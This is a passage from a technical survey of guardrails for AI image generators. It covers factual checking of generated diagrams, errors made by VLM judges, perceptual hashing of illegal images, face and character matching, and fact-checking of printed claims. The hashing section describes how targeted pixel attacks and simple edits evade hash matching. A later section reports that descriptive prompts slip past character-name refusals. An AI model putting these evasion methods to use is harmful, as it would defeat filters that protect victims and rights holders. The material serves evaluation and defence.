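Both methods take their requirements from the wording of the prompt, and "a molecule of ethanol" doesn't mention two carbon atoms. In an example from Lim and colleagues, VQAScore rates incorrect drawings of ethanol above a correct one. Some current checkers keep this limit on purpose. The verifier instructions in *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026), for example, require every question to come from a fact stated explicitly in the prompt. That is reasonable for testing whether a generator follows instructions, but a user would have to state the chemistry in the prompt before the verifier could check it.

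Two benchmarks check more than whether an image matches its prompt. I-HallA pairs prompts about science and history with real images and with incorrect ones from OpenAI's DALL·E 3. T2I-FactualBench uses reference images to assess features that the prompt leaves out. Lim and colleagues object that T2I-FactualBench doesn't distinguish facts from the usual way of depicting something, so they give their own definition.

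### Facts and drawing conventions

They define a fact as something a person can verify objectively from the picture, if necessary with a reliable source related to the prompt. A picture of a water molecule has to show two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom in a bent arrangement. Colouring oxygen red and labelling hydrogen "H" are conventions, so a picture can be correct without them.

The required facts depend on the prompt. "Three dogs" requires three animals that look like dogs, while "three French bulldogs" also requires the face and build of the breed. "The Statue of Liberty in 1890" requires a copper-brown statue, because the green patina had not yet formed. Lim and colleagues sort such facts into three levels:

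- Level 1 covers the main object and scene, such as whether the picture shows the Statue of Liberty or something like it.
- Level 2 covers the key components, such as the copper colour, the torch in the raised right hand and the tablet in the left.
- Level 3 covers fine detail, such as the seven spikes on the crown and the date on the tablet.

Facts and conventions are hard to separate in practice. A checker can tell which ball in a drawing is oxygen only by its colour, its size or a label, so it needs the conventions to count the atoms. The number of atoms shown also depends on the type of drawing. Chemists often use skeletal formulas, which leave out the hydrogens attached to carbon. A correct skeletal formula of ethanol shows only one hydrogen, so a check for exactly six would wrongly fail it.

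In *Knowledge Visualization*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2026) judge pictures by textbook standards, so their requirements include conventions. Whether to enforce conventions can depend on the product. A publisher whose diagrams all show oxygen in red has a reason to reject one that shows it in blue, but the same rejection by a general-purpose generator would be a false block.

A third option is to write the permitted variation into the check. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *KnowVis*, a benchmark of factual knowledge in generated pictures. One of its prompts is for a torii, the gate at the entrance to a Japanese shrine. The checker's notes allow a curved or straight top beam, and vermilion paint, bare wood or stone, but not a Chinese-style archway. This works well if somebody who knows the subject writes the notes.

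### How FAGER checks a picture

FAGER, the system that Lim and colleagues built on their definition, uses two existing models without further training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini handles the text, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open VLM, looks at the images. They work through six steps:

1. **Propose facts.** The language model lists the facts that the prompt states or implies, sorted by level and by category, such as counting, shape or relation.
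2. **Extract visible facts.** The VLM lists what it can see in a reference image from a benchmark or Google Image Search. This helps most with products and official designs, whose appearance the language model may not know.
3. **Verify the list.** The language model merges both lists. It adds missing facts that define the subject and removes anything unnecessary, invisible or merely conventional.
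4. **Write the questions.** It turns each fact into one question to which a correct picture gives the answer "yes".
5. **Answer from the image.** The VLM answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" and gives a one-sentence reason. It must answer "unknown" if the detail is hidden, blurred or too small to judge.
6. **Keep, edit or regenerate.** The system chooses one of these actions from the score.

The questions are worded so that one uncertainty doesn't lower the score on several of them. If an object in the picture may or may not be an apple, the checker asks whether "the main object" is on the table, so the doubt affects only the question of whether it is an apple. The VLM also has to answer from the picture alone, without using background knowledge of the subject. This is probably a useful precaution, since a VLM that has learned ethanol's formula might report six hydrogens without counting them.

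Each "yes" scores 1, each "unknown" 0.5 and each "no" 0. With n questions and an answer score aᵢ for each, the total on a scale of 0 to 100 is

score = (100 / n) × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The system scores the Level 1 questions first. If the score is below 20, it regenerates the picture with an extra constraint in the prompt and skips the other levels. Otherwise it scores all the questions together and keeps the picture if the total is above 95. If the total is 95 or lower, it edits the picture with an instruction that covers only the errors, such as changing the statue to copper-brown. The new picture can go through the check again, although Lim and colleagues ran only one round of changes.

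They chose 20 and 95 as practical settings, but the effect of 95 depends on the length of the list. One "no" among n questions leaves a score of 100(n − 1)/n, which is above 95 only if n is greater than 20. The system therefore can't keep a picture with a known error if the list has 20 or fewer questions, but it can if the list is longer. KnowVis avoids this by multiplying its item scores, each 1 or 0, so one failed requirement fails the picture however long the list is. Multiplication seems the better rule for a guardrail, while an average is more useful for comparing generators.

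### Scoring an ethanol drawing

The list below illustrates what FAGER might check in a ball-and-stick drawing of ethanol, applied to three imaginary pictures. The first has an extra hydrogen on the carbon next to the oxygen. The second shows dimethyl ether, which has the same nine atoms as ethanol. The third is correct, but the viewing angle hides one hydrogen at the far end of the molecule.

| Question | Extra hydrogen | Dimethyl ether | Hidden hydrogen |
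|---|---|---|---|
| Does the picture show one molecule? (Level 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Are there exactly two carbons? (Level 2) | yes | yes | yes |
| Is there exactly one oxygen? (Level 2) | yes | yes | yes |
| Are there exactly six hydrogens? (Level 2) | no | yes | unknown |
| Are the two carbons joined to each other? (Level 3) | yes | no | yes |
| Is the oxygen joined to one carbon and one hydrogen? (Level 3) | yes | no | yes |
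| Does one carbon have three hydrogens? (Level 3) | yes | yes | unknown |
| Does the other carbon have two hydrogens? (Level 3) | no | no | yes |
| **Score** | **6/8 = 75** | **5/8 = 62.5** | **7/8 = 87.5** |

The system sends all three pictures to the editor. This is the right decision for the drawing with the extra hydrogen, although the one wrong atom made it fail two questions that were meant to be independent. The dimethyl ether drawing would probably be easier to redo than to edit, because the oxygen has to move from the middle of the molecule to the end. But the system doesn't regenerate it, because it passes the Level 1 question.

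The checker wrongly blocks the drawing with the hidden hydrogen. The editor might then just turn the molecule a little, which does no harm, but it could also add a seventh hydrogen to make up for the one the checker missed.

The result depends heavily on the list of questions. If it stopped after the first four, a picture of dimethyl ether would score 100 and the system would keep it. FAGER takes its facts from what a language model learned in training and from a reference image. If the model omits a fact, the system doesn't check for it. If the model produces a false one and the verification step doesn't remove it, the system changes accurate pictures to match the error.

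### How well the scores track the facts

There is no accepted scale for how factual a picture is, so Lim and colleagues used an A/B test. For each prompt, they took a real reference image and a generated one and scored both. A metric got the pair right if

score(real image) ≥ score(generated image)

They compared FAGER with VQAScore and with FineGRAIN, a recent question-answering metric that covers 27 kinds of failure.

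| Dataset | Pairs | VQAScore | FineGRAIN | FAGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-HallA, science | 99 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| I-HallA, history | 99 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Amazon product photographs | 50 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Objects specific to a culture | 30 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| T2I-FactualBench, single objects | 100 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

VQAScore did worse than chance on four of the five datasets. A metric that checks a picture only against the prompt apparently tends to score the generated picture higher, perhaps because the generator made it to fit that prompt.

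FAGER's lead is harder to interpret because the test counts ties as correct. A metric that gave every image the same score would get 1.00 on every dataset. VQAScore almost never ties because it returns a probability with many decimal places, but a score based on a short list of questions often will. Lim and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a generated picture may also be correct. This makes sense for three of the datasets but less sense for I-HallA, which includes DALL·E 3 images as examples of errors, so a tie means the metric missed an error. The published accuracies don't separate wins from ties.

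The test may also favour FAGER, which builds its list of facts partly from a reference image. The culture dataset has only one such image for each prompt, so the same photograph was probably used both to help write the questions and to answer them.

Even so, real photographs sometimes score lower than generated pictures. For a prompt about the Alexanderplatz station in Berlin, one question was whether the visible station name included "Alexanderplatz". The name wasn't visible in the real photograph, which scored 0.75, while the generated picture scored 1.00. The photograph is accurate by any normal standard, so the fault is in the list of questions, which required a detail that an accurate picture need not show.

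A small human study provides limited evidence in favor of FAGER. Five annotators rated ten pairs from the product dataset and ten from the culture dataset. FAGER agreed with their preference on eight product pairs and nine culture pairs, while FineGRAIN agreed on four and eight.

Yu and colleagues provide better evidence against the older metrics. They compared the metrics with human labels on the knowledge questions in KnowVis. VQAScore's rank correlation with the human pass rate was 0.25 in natural science, 0.04 in formal science (which includes mathematics), and 0.19 in subjects such as history and architecture. CLIPScore did no better overall. The benchmark's own VLM judge had correlations between 0.88 and 0.95. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the judge and the human annotators used the same questions, and VQAScore ran on a smaller model because of limited memory. But a correlation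 near zero is too low for VQAScore to be used to check facts in mathematics.

Lim and colleagues also measured whether FAGER's corrections improve pictures. They generated pictures with FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, and used an editing model from the same family to carry out FAGER's instructions. The average score rose from 62.2 to 88.2 on the product prompts, from 60.2 to 89.4 on the culture prompts and from 74.6 to 81.2 on the history prompts. FAGER produced these scores itself, and the editing instructions were based on its own questions, so the gains show that the editor can meet FAGER's criteria. An independent judge would have to confirm that the pictures are more accurate. Two other measures, CLIPScore and similarity to real reference images, hardly changed, so the edits probably didn't damage the pictures in other ways.

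No generator in the comparison averaged above 95 on any dataset. The highest average was 90.8, for Google's Nano Banana Pro on science prompts. A guardrail that released only pictures marked "keep" would therefore hold back some output even from a strong generator.

### Scientific errors as violated constraints

Zhao and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of sets. For a prompt x, they write the requirements as

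C(x) = {c₁, c₂, …, c_N}

where each constraint is a rule that a checker can test, about an object, a position, a label or a convention. The errors in a picture I are the constraints it breaks,

V(I, C) = {cᵢ in C(x) such that I ⊭ cᵢ}

where ⊭ means "does not satisfy". For the drawing with the extra hydrogen, V contains the constraint of six hydrogens in total and the constraint of two on the carbon next to the oxygen. For a correct drawing V is empty. Unlike an average, the set records which rules the picture broke, and a long list can't dilute a failure. It has no place for "unknown", however, so a checker has to put a hidden atom on one side or the other.

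KE-Check works in two stages. It first expands a brief prompt into a detailed description, with the relevant knowledge and instructions for layout, line style and colour, and generates a picture from it. In the second stage, a VLM writes a checklist from the description and tests the picture against each item. It then combines the violations into one set of editing instructions, because separate corrections could conflict and the editor should leave the correct parts of the picture alone.

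To test the system, Zhao and colleagues built KVBench from more than 30 school textbooks. It covers 150 concepts in each of six subjects and has prompts in English and Chinese, with 5,158 checklist items. The score is the share of items that a picture satisfies. They added KE-Check's parts one at a time to Qwen-Image, an open generator from Alibaba.

| Version | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
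|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image alone | 20.1% | 25.7% |
| With the expanded prompt | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| With expansion and editing, but no checklist | 46.5% | 30.7% |
| Full KE-Check | 47.7% | 30.2% |

The expanded prompt produced more than half of the gain in Chinese, and the editing produced most of the rest. The checklist raised the Chinese score by about one point and lowered the English score by half a point. Without the checklist, the VLM compared the picture with the expanded description and wrote corrections. So violated constraints are useful for defining and recording errors, but there is little evidence that itemising them leads to better repairs.

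Even in Chinese, the finished pictures met fewer than half of the textbook requirements, so the results don't support Zhao and colleagues' statement that the final picture satisfies all constraints. One likely reason for the shortfall is that KE-Check writes its checklist from its own description, without access to a textbook. If the description leaves out a bond or gets it wrong, the checklist will too.

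The four proprietary generators in the comparison also did badly with brief prompts. Gemini 3 Pro Image met 51.4% of the requirements in Chinese, the best result in either language, but only 34.4% in English. OpenAI's GPT-Image met 40.9% in Chinese and 41.6% in English. With KE-Check, Qwen-Image came second in Chinese but still scored below all four in English.

### What recent generators get wrong

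Yu and colleagues tested pictures made in April 2026 by ten generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2, FLUX.2 Pro and Midjourney V7. The main part of KnowVis has 1,622 prompts covering 240 small units of knowledge. A typical unit is that a convex lens brings parallel rays of light together, so a picture in which the rays spread apart is wrong even if the lens and rays are drawn perfectly. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement.

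People labelled 480 pictures from six of the generators. Yu and colleagues' published agreement figures imply that 297 of the pictures (62%) broke at least one requirement. The prompts deliberately test knowledge, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably lower. But the result suggests that a fact check in a product that draws teaching diagrams would have to stop or repair much of the output.

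Nano Banana 2 ranked first and Midjourney V7 last, although people rated Midjourney's pictures highly for aesthetics. A picture's attractiveness is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. Nano Banana 2 had web and image search switched on, so part of its lead may come from looking things up.

The generators usually drew the right objects but did worse on the relations between them and on labels, arrows and formulas. In KVBench, missing or extra objects were the most common type of error. Both results can be true, because generators can get most objects right and still make most of their errors on objects if there are many more questions about objects than about anything else. Textbook diagrams also tend to have many parts. Either way, a checker that only identifies the objects in a picture would approve many incorrect diagrams.

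Some of these errors occur because the generator doesn't apply knowledge that the prompt leaves unstated. When Yu and colleagues rewrote 240 prompts as direct visual instructions containing the relevant facts, the pass rate rose from 27% to 41%. On prompts that require reasoning, it doubled from 13% to 26%. Expanding the prompt helped, as it did in KE-Check, but about 59% of the pictures still failed. On KVBench, detailed prompts lowered the scores of some weaker models, such as Janus-Pro and OmniGen2, which seem to have trouble following long instructions. Finished pictures therefore still need to be checked, even when the prompt includes the relevant facts.

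### Details that are missing, hidden or added

A checker may fail to find a required detail because the generator left it out or because something covers it. KVBench allows only "yes" and "no", so it probably counts both cases as errors. FAGER gives half a point for anything that its VLM can't see, so with ten or fewer questions, a picture with one "unknown" can score at most 95.

A deployer could instead decide, for each requirement, whether the detail must be visible. In a teaching diagram, all the hydrogens should be visible because students will count them, so a hidden atom is a fault. The back legs of a horse seen from the front don't need to be visible, so the checker could drop that question from the total. None of these systems makes this distinction for each question, although FAGER's verification step could include it.

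An image generator can also add details that nobody requested. Leaving the boiling point off the ethanol drawing isn't an error, because nobody asked for it, but a wrong one would mislead the class. KnowVis covers such details with optional items, which the judge marks "not applicable" if they are absent and fails only if they are present and incorrect. Another type of item covers unexpected additions, for which the judge writes new questions after seeing the picture. However, whether a picture passes depends only on the required items. A guardrail would have to change this rule so that a wrong optional label could block the output.

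Another way to catch additions is to start from the picture. In *EviScene* (2026), a VLM receives only an image, names the main real-world fact or situation it presents, and judges whether that is correct. This also works for images without a known prompt, such as news pictures. But the VLM checks only one central fact, so it could easily approve a drawing of ethanol and miss an error in the label in the corner.

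### Errors of the VLM judge

All these systems rely on a VLM to answer the questions. Zhao and colleagues compared three VLMs with human experts on KVBench. Qwen2.5-VL, which they used for the benchmark, agreed with the experts on 80% of the answers, GPT-4o on 81% and Gemini 2.0 on 74%. Differences of a point or two between methods on that benchmark therefore mean very little.

KnowVis uses a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as its judge. The judge agreed with people on 94.5% of individual questions but missed about 20% of the incorrect items. Yu and colleagues then reran the judge with the same settings and tried two other models. The table converts their percentages into numbers of pictures.

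| Judge | Incorrect pictures passed (of 297) | Correct pictures failed (of 183) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44 (15%) | 13 (7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, second run | 56 (19%) | 23 (13%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62 (21%) | 18 (10%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 (19%) | 17 (9%) |

In its first run, the judge would have released 214 pictures, of which 44 were wrong. That would cut the share of wrong pictures from 62% to 21%, a big improvement but not enough for a textbook. The first run may also overstate the judge's accuracy, because Yu and colleagues had used half of the 480 prompts to refine its instructions. They don't know why the second run was worse.

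Changing the judge moved no generator more than two places in the ranking. That stability matters for a benchmark, where errors on single pictures tend to average out. But a guardrail decides about one picture at a time, so a stable ranking doesn't protect its users.

Some of the judge's errors are in perception or spatial reasoning. One requirement was that a bride have her back to a group of women. The judge passed a picture in which she had her back to the viewer, because it confused the viewer with the women. It also wrongly accepted that points on a graph lay at about ±2.24. Accuracy on questions about relations was 89%, below the average for all questions.

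The judge also overlooks duplicates. It tends to pass a requirement once it finds one correct instance, even if there are incorrect ones. If a drawing wrongly gives ethanol two oxygen–hydrogen groups, the judge might find one and pass the drawing. Wording such as "exactly one" should help, and Yu and colleagues plan to add explicit checks for counts and duplicates but haven't tested them yet. In other cases the judge is too strict. It failed a picture because the decorative lettering on a sailor's chart was gibberish.

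People don't always agree about these questions either. Five annotators labelled 288 items, and all five agreed on 83% of them. They split three to two on 7%, so part of the disagreement between the judge and the human labels comes from questions without a clear answer.

The judge's performance also depends on reference material that a live guardrail may not have. Each question in KnowVis comes with background knowledge and criteria for passing, and some have a reference photograph. A model with web search drafted this material, and people reviewed it. Without the written background, the share of the judge's "fail" verdicts that were correct fell from 92% to 85%. A guardrail that accepts any prompt would have to write the background and criteria itself within seconds, without human review, and would probably make more mistakes than the judge did in these tests.

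## Comparing a picture with reference images

FAGER and KnowVis check each picture against a list of requirements. If the deployer already has a reference image for the picture, face or character that must not appear, a guardrail can compare the output with that image instead. Text guardrails work similarly when they search an answer for a banned string or a copied passage.

How closely a picture must match a reference image depends on what the deployer wants to block. The strictest comparison finds only identical files. Looser ones also find edited copies, new pictures with similar content, other pictures of the same person, or new drawings of the same character. A looser comparison catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable pictures.

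### Hashes and known illegal images

A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Identical files always give the same string, and two different files almost never share one. The guardrail stores the strings of forbidden pictures and blocks any output whose string is on the list. This method needs no threshold, and false blocks practically never happen. But saving a forbidden picture again with slightly more compression changes the whole string, so the copy gets through.

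A perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture changes a little. Meta's PDQ, for example, converts a picture to shades of grey, shrinks it and measures 256 coarse patterns of light and dark. Each pattern gives one bit, depending on whether its value is above or below the median. The score is the number of bits in which the output's hash h differs from the reference's hash r, and the guardrail declares a match if

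d(h, r) ≤ T

where T is the threshold. Microsoft's PhotoDNA works on similar principles, while newer hashes, such as Apple's NeuralHash, use a neural network to produce the bits.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight hashes of the newer kind, four of which are in the table. The ordinary edits include compression, cropping and rotation. In a targeted attack, an attacker who knows the hash and its threshold adjusts the pixels until the picture no longer matches.

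| Hash | Missed after ordinary edits | Missed after a targeted attack | Unrelated pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| SSCD | 0.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| C-PDNA | 0.8% | 94.2% | 5.9% |
| C-PDQ | 0.0% | 94.7% | 100% |

C-PDQ matched every ordinary edit, but also every pair of unrelated pictures, so a guardrail with these settings would block everything.

Earlier tests found more weaknesses. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that filters, rotation and mirroring defeat PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. Cropping and added borders also defeat PhotoDNA and PDQ. NeuralHash did better in the 2026 test, perhaps because the edits were milder or the threshold was looser. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) found PDQ nearly perfect on resized and converted pictures but much worse on rotated and cropped ones.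 A deployer can store extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of each reference, but these hashes work well only with a very different threshold.

A deployer sets the threshold by measuring the distances between unrelated pictures and between originals and their edited copies, then picking a value between the two groups. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) reports these distances for a million images with seven kinds of edit. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) uses thresholds that wrongly flag 1% of harmless images, which for PDQ allows about 83 of the 256 bits to differ.

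A false-alarm rate of one percent is far too high for a large service. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) estimated what would happen if WhatsApp compared the 4.5 billion images its users share each day with a database of 100,000 illegal ones. PDQ would wrongly flag about 1 million images a day at a threshold of 70 bits and about 130 million at 85. The estimate assumes that one shared image in ten million is illegal, or about 450 a day, so even at 70 bits there would be more than 2,000 false alarms for every illegal image.

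Sun and colleagues propose a defence against targeted attacks that compares many slightly noisy copies of both pictures and takes the majority result. It also alters each reference a little before publication, so that later changes are less likely to push a copy past the threshold. Together, the two steps lowered the success rate of targeted attacks from 98.6% to 11.8% across the eight hashes. For SSCD, however, misses after ordinary edits rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. Taking the majority result alone lowered the success rate only to 43.8%. This is the relevant figure for illegal images, because nobody can alter a reference already in circulation.

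Hash lists are less useful for image generators than for messaging services. A generator nearly always makes a new picture, which won't match any known one even if its content is illegal. The lists are more useful for checking pictures that users upload for editing, and outputs that barely differ from the upload. Detecting new child sexual abuse material requires a classifier, such as the one OpenAI uses.

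### Embeddings and near-copies of training pictures

Cosine similarity, which the Stable Diffusion safety checker uses to compare a picture with a forbidden concept, also works for two pictures. If their embeddings were just (3, 4) and (4, 3), each of length 5, the similarity would be

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

Suppose a deployer wants to block Doraemon, a blue robot cat from a Japanese comic, and has one reference picture of him. The similarities below are invented.

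| Picture | Similarity to the reference | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Doraemon facing the viewer | 0.94 | block |
| A similar round blue robot without ears | 0.83 | pass |
| Doraemon in a pencil sketch | 0.79 | block |
| A blue toy cat | 0.74 | pass |
| Doraemon from behind | 0.71 | block |
| A pirate from another comic | 0.41 | pass |

The guardrail blocks every picture that scores at or above the threshold.

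| Threshold | Missed violations | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.70 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

No threshold classifies all six pictures correctly, because the similar robot scores higher than two of the pictures of Doraemon. The deployer could add reference pictures of him from behind and as a sketch, but each extra reference also makes a harmless picture more likely to match.

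The errors depend on what the embedding model learned. CLIP's embeddings reflect subject and style, so two unrelated photographs of the same breed of dog may get a high similarity score. SSCD was trained to find copies of the same picture, so it should score that pair low, but it would probably miss a new drawing of a protected character.

A developer can also use embeddings to check whether a generator has reproduced a memorised training picture. The developer computes an embedding for every training picture, finds the one nearest to the output's embedding, and blocks the output if the two are too similar. An outside company usually can't do this because it doesn't have the training pictures.

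*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) measured how similar each of 2,500 human artworks was to the nearest other work in the same style, and set its threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. It then compared 2,500 pictures from each of two AI models with the human works. CLIP similarity flagged none of the AI pictures. The other metrics, including one that compares pixel structure, flagged some, but in every case the AI picture had a different subject from the human work. For instance, five AI pictures matched a religious scene by Correggio because they had similar warm colours and painterly textures. A guardrail that relied on the other metrics would have blocked pictures for their style alone.

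### Faces and real people's likenesses

Face matching also uses embeddings, but of faces instead of whole pictures. The software finds each face, crops it and rotates it so that the eyes are level. A neural network then turns it into an embedding. The network has learned to give photographs of the same person similar embeddings, even if the lighting, expression or background differs. The guardrail compares the embedding with those of protected people's faces and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

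The threshold usually comes from tests on pairs of different people, and it has to be stricter for a longer list of protected people. If a comparison with the wrong person produces a false match with probability p, and the list contains N people, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)^N

if the comparisons are independent. With p at one in a million and 10,000 people on the list, the guardrail would wrongly match about one face in a hundred. Relatives and lookalikes make this worse. A profile view, a mask or a heavy drawing style can make the guardrail miss a real match. A caricature may be obvious to every viewer and still defeat a network that learned from photographs.

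Google Cloud's documentation for its image generators lists a celebrity filter that covers both prompts and output images, but it doesn't give the method or the threshold. The filter applies to photorealistic pictures, so it apparently doesn't cover a cartoon of a politician. Another filter blocks any person or face if the request's settings don't allow people. This filter doesn't have to identify anyone, so it also protects private individuals, whom a celebrity list leaves out, but it blocks invented people too.

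In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), Hoag, Modas and colleagues tested 14 generators in March 2026 with prompts for celebrities, characters and logos. Celebrities appeared in the outputs least often, although the generators refused these prompts less often than most others. For example, a VLM recognised the actor Daniel Craig in 19 of 56 attempts, and the generators refused only 7. The published figures don't show whether the generators are bad at drawing real people or the VLM is bad at recognising them.

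### Copyrighted characters

A character can appear in any pose, costume or drawing style, so a deployer needs a looser comparison than a hash or a single embedding. A VLM can compare the output with a reference picture and report whether both show the same character, as a yes or no, a grade, or the probability of "yes". The deployer can set a threshold on that probability, but the wording of the question also affects how strict the check is.

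*MDMR-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence on how well VLMs judge pictures alongside references. Five people and several VLMs saw an instruction, its reference pictures and a generated picture, then answered yes-or-no questions about the result. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Doubao 1.8 each agreed with most of the people on about 85% of answers. The questions tested whether generators had followed their references, so accuracy could differ for forbidden characters.

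Other checks ask the VLM to recognise a character without a reference. Hoag and colleagues tried this with 14 open VLMs on 14,809 images, about 46% of which contained the character, celebrity or logo in question. The best model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, had an F1 score of 0.713 and an accuracy of 0.677. Flagging every image would have given an F1 of 0.635. Judging by the published scores, the model missed about 14% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 48% of the other images. Some of those flags may have been right, because the annotators looked for one particular character, person or logo in each image, while the VLM looked for any.

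Lookalikes cause many of the false blocks. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested older VLMs on pictures of five characters and on pictures that only resemble them. GPT-4o flagged every picture of Batman, but 63% of the pictures it flagged were lookalikes. Adding labelled example pictures to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's average precision across the five characters from 0.52 to 0.63.

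The character part of RevGen, a benchmark from September 2026, separates these cases. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RevGen to test a guardrail that works during generation. The policy forbids only five characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob.

| Category | Examples | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled characters | Doraemon, SpongeBob | block |
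| Uncontrolled characters | Luffy, Conan | pass |
| Companions from the same franchise | Nobita, Patrick Star | pass |
| Lookalikes | a round blue robot animal without ears | pass |

A forbidden character's companions are difficult because they share its drawing style and often its setting. An embedding of the whole picture may therefore place Patrick Star close to SpongeBob. If the two appear together, the guardrail should block the picture because of SpongeBob.

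Wang and colleagues ran the prompts through five open generators and had a VLM, Qwen3.7-Plus, label the pictures without a reference image. Across the generators, it found Doraemon in 83% to 94% of the pictures made from prompts that named him, but found Elsa in only 22% to 67% of hers. The labelling rule may explain part of the gap. It requires a near-perfect resemblance, so a picture with the wrong hairstyle doesn't count. This probably excludes more pictures of Elsa than of Doraemon, because she is a human figure whom viewers know by her hair and dress.

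Among the 7,501 prompts without a controlled character, the VLM found one in only two to five pictures per generator. This is limited evidence about lookalikes, because most of these prompts may be easy and lookalikes have no separate figure. The VLM's own labels also served as the correct answers. In a manual check of about 1,000 labels, more than 98% were accurate, but the check covered nudity and gore as well as characters.

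A guardrail can't rely on the prompt to distinguish these categories, because a request for a lookalike may produce the real character. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. In Hoag and colleagues' tests, two Amazon generators and one from Runway refused about 80% of prompts that named a character, celebrity or logo. When the prompts described one without naming it, the 14 generators refused 7% to 8% on average, and 27% to 28% of the prompts led to a picture that the VLM flagged. The VLM's many false flags make the 27% to 28% figure uncertain, but the refusal rate doesn't depend on the VLM.

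### References for what a picture should look like

A reference can also show what a picture should contain. The guardrail then blocks or regenerates an output that differs too much from the reference. FAGER does this when it uses reference images to write its questions.

In *Gen-Searcher*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the web for facts and reference pictures, which it passes to an image generator. To test it, they built KnowGen, a set of 630 prompts on subjects from chemistry to film. GPT-4.1 compares each generated picture with the prompt and a reference picture.

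The judge's instructions require stable features to match, such as the face, the design of the clothes, an emblem or the front of a building. The output may have a different camera angle or layout, and the instructions rule out comparing pixels. An output that shows a generic knight instead of a particular one scores zero. If a key detail is too small or blurred to verify, the judge must lower the score.

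GPT-4.1 gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four qualities, which form a weighted total:

K-Score = 0.1 × faithfulness + 0.4 × visual correctness + 0.4 × text accuracy + 0.1 × aesthetics

Visual correctness is the part of the K-Score that depends most on the reference. A picture with the wrong face can still score 0.6 if everything else is perfect, so a guardrail for identity should use visual correctness alone.

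On a scale of 0 to 100, Google's Nano Banana Pro averaged 39.5 for visual correctness on science and general knowledge and 30.5 on popular culture and news. With Gen-Searcher, those scores rose to 45.1 and 43.0. Qwen-Image's scores rose from 6.8 to 26.9 in the first category and from 7.6 to 25.3 in the second. Finding reference pictures clearly helps, but most outputs would still fail a strict check.

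KnowGen uses reference images that Nano Banana Pro, an AI image generator, made from the search results. People verified the samples, but any error they missed would count against a generator that drew the subject correctly. The comparison may also favour Nano Banana Pro's own pictures. A deployer who wants accurate pictures of a product would do better to use official photographs as references.

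### Consent, parody and the law

*AMCR* (2025), a system for assessing copyright risk, declares an infringement if

D(I_g, I_r) > τ

where D measures the similarity between the generated picture I_g and the protected picture I_r, and τ is a threshold. The law usually requires more than this. Copyright generally protects a particular expression and leaves ideas and styles free, and a person who arrives at a similar work independently hasn't copied anything. The user may also have a licence. Hoag and colleagues accordingly state that their test for recognisable characters differs from the legal one.

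Parody is especially hard for a similarity check because a parody has to resemble its target to be understood. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested a language model that scores similarity under EU copyright law. The scores were more reliable for very high or very low similarity than for borderline cases, and they varied most for characters and pastiche. Borderline pictures are unlikely to be easier to score reliably.

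A picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. An advertisement that an actor has approved can be identical to a fake one. A guardrail can tell them apart only if the deployer keeps a record of who has given permission, and for which uses, and checks the user's account against it. The same record could let a film studio generate its own characters while the guardrail blocks them for everyone else. A guardrail against child sexual abuse material needs no such record, because no permission could make the material legal.

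## Pictures that carry words, data and claims about events

A fake newspaper page may contain no protected face or character, so a comparison with reference images finds no match. A policy classifier may also pass it, because a page of print is neither violent nor sexual. The harm comes from what the headline claims. Early image generators garbled most of their lettering, but current ones produce readable newspapers, charts, official letters and screenshots. These pictures contain sentences that a text fact-checker can check.

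### Checking the printed words

Suppose a generator produces a newspaper page with the headline "Health ministry withdraws measles vaccine after 40 deaths". To check it, a guardrail first has to read the text, either by having a VLM transcribe the page or by using optical character recognition (OCR) software to convert the pictured letters into characters. It can then proceed as FActScore does, by extracting the claims that the ministry withdrew the vaccine and that 40 people died, searching the ministry's announcements and news archives, and judging whether these sources support each claim, contradict it or don't mention it.

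The reading step adds its own errors. OCR may drop a decimal point or run two columns together. A VLM usually handles layout better, but it may replace a misprinted digit with a more plausible one. A transcript also leaves out the visual context. If "HOAX" runs across the page in red, the transcript contains the headline and one stray word, and the checker may treat the headline as a serious claim. The model that judges the claims should therefore receive the picture as well.

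Fabricated events cause more trouble at the last step. A ministry won't have denied a withdrawal that someone has only just invented, so the search will often find no mention of it. Blocking every unmentioned claim will also block a poster for a village fair and a true story from this morning, but allowing them all will release most invented news. A deployer could require supporting evidence only for pictures that look like news or official documents, which would at least allow the fair poster.

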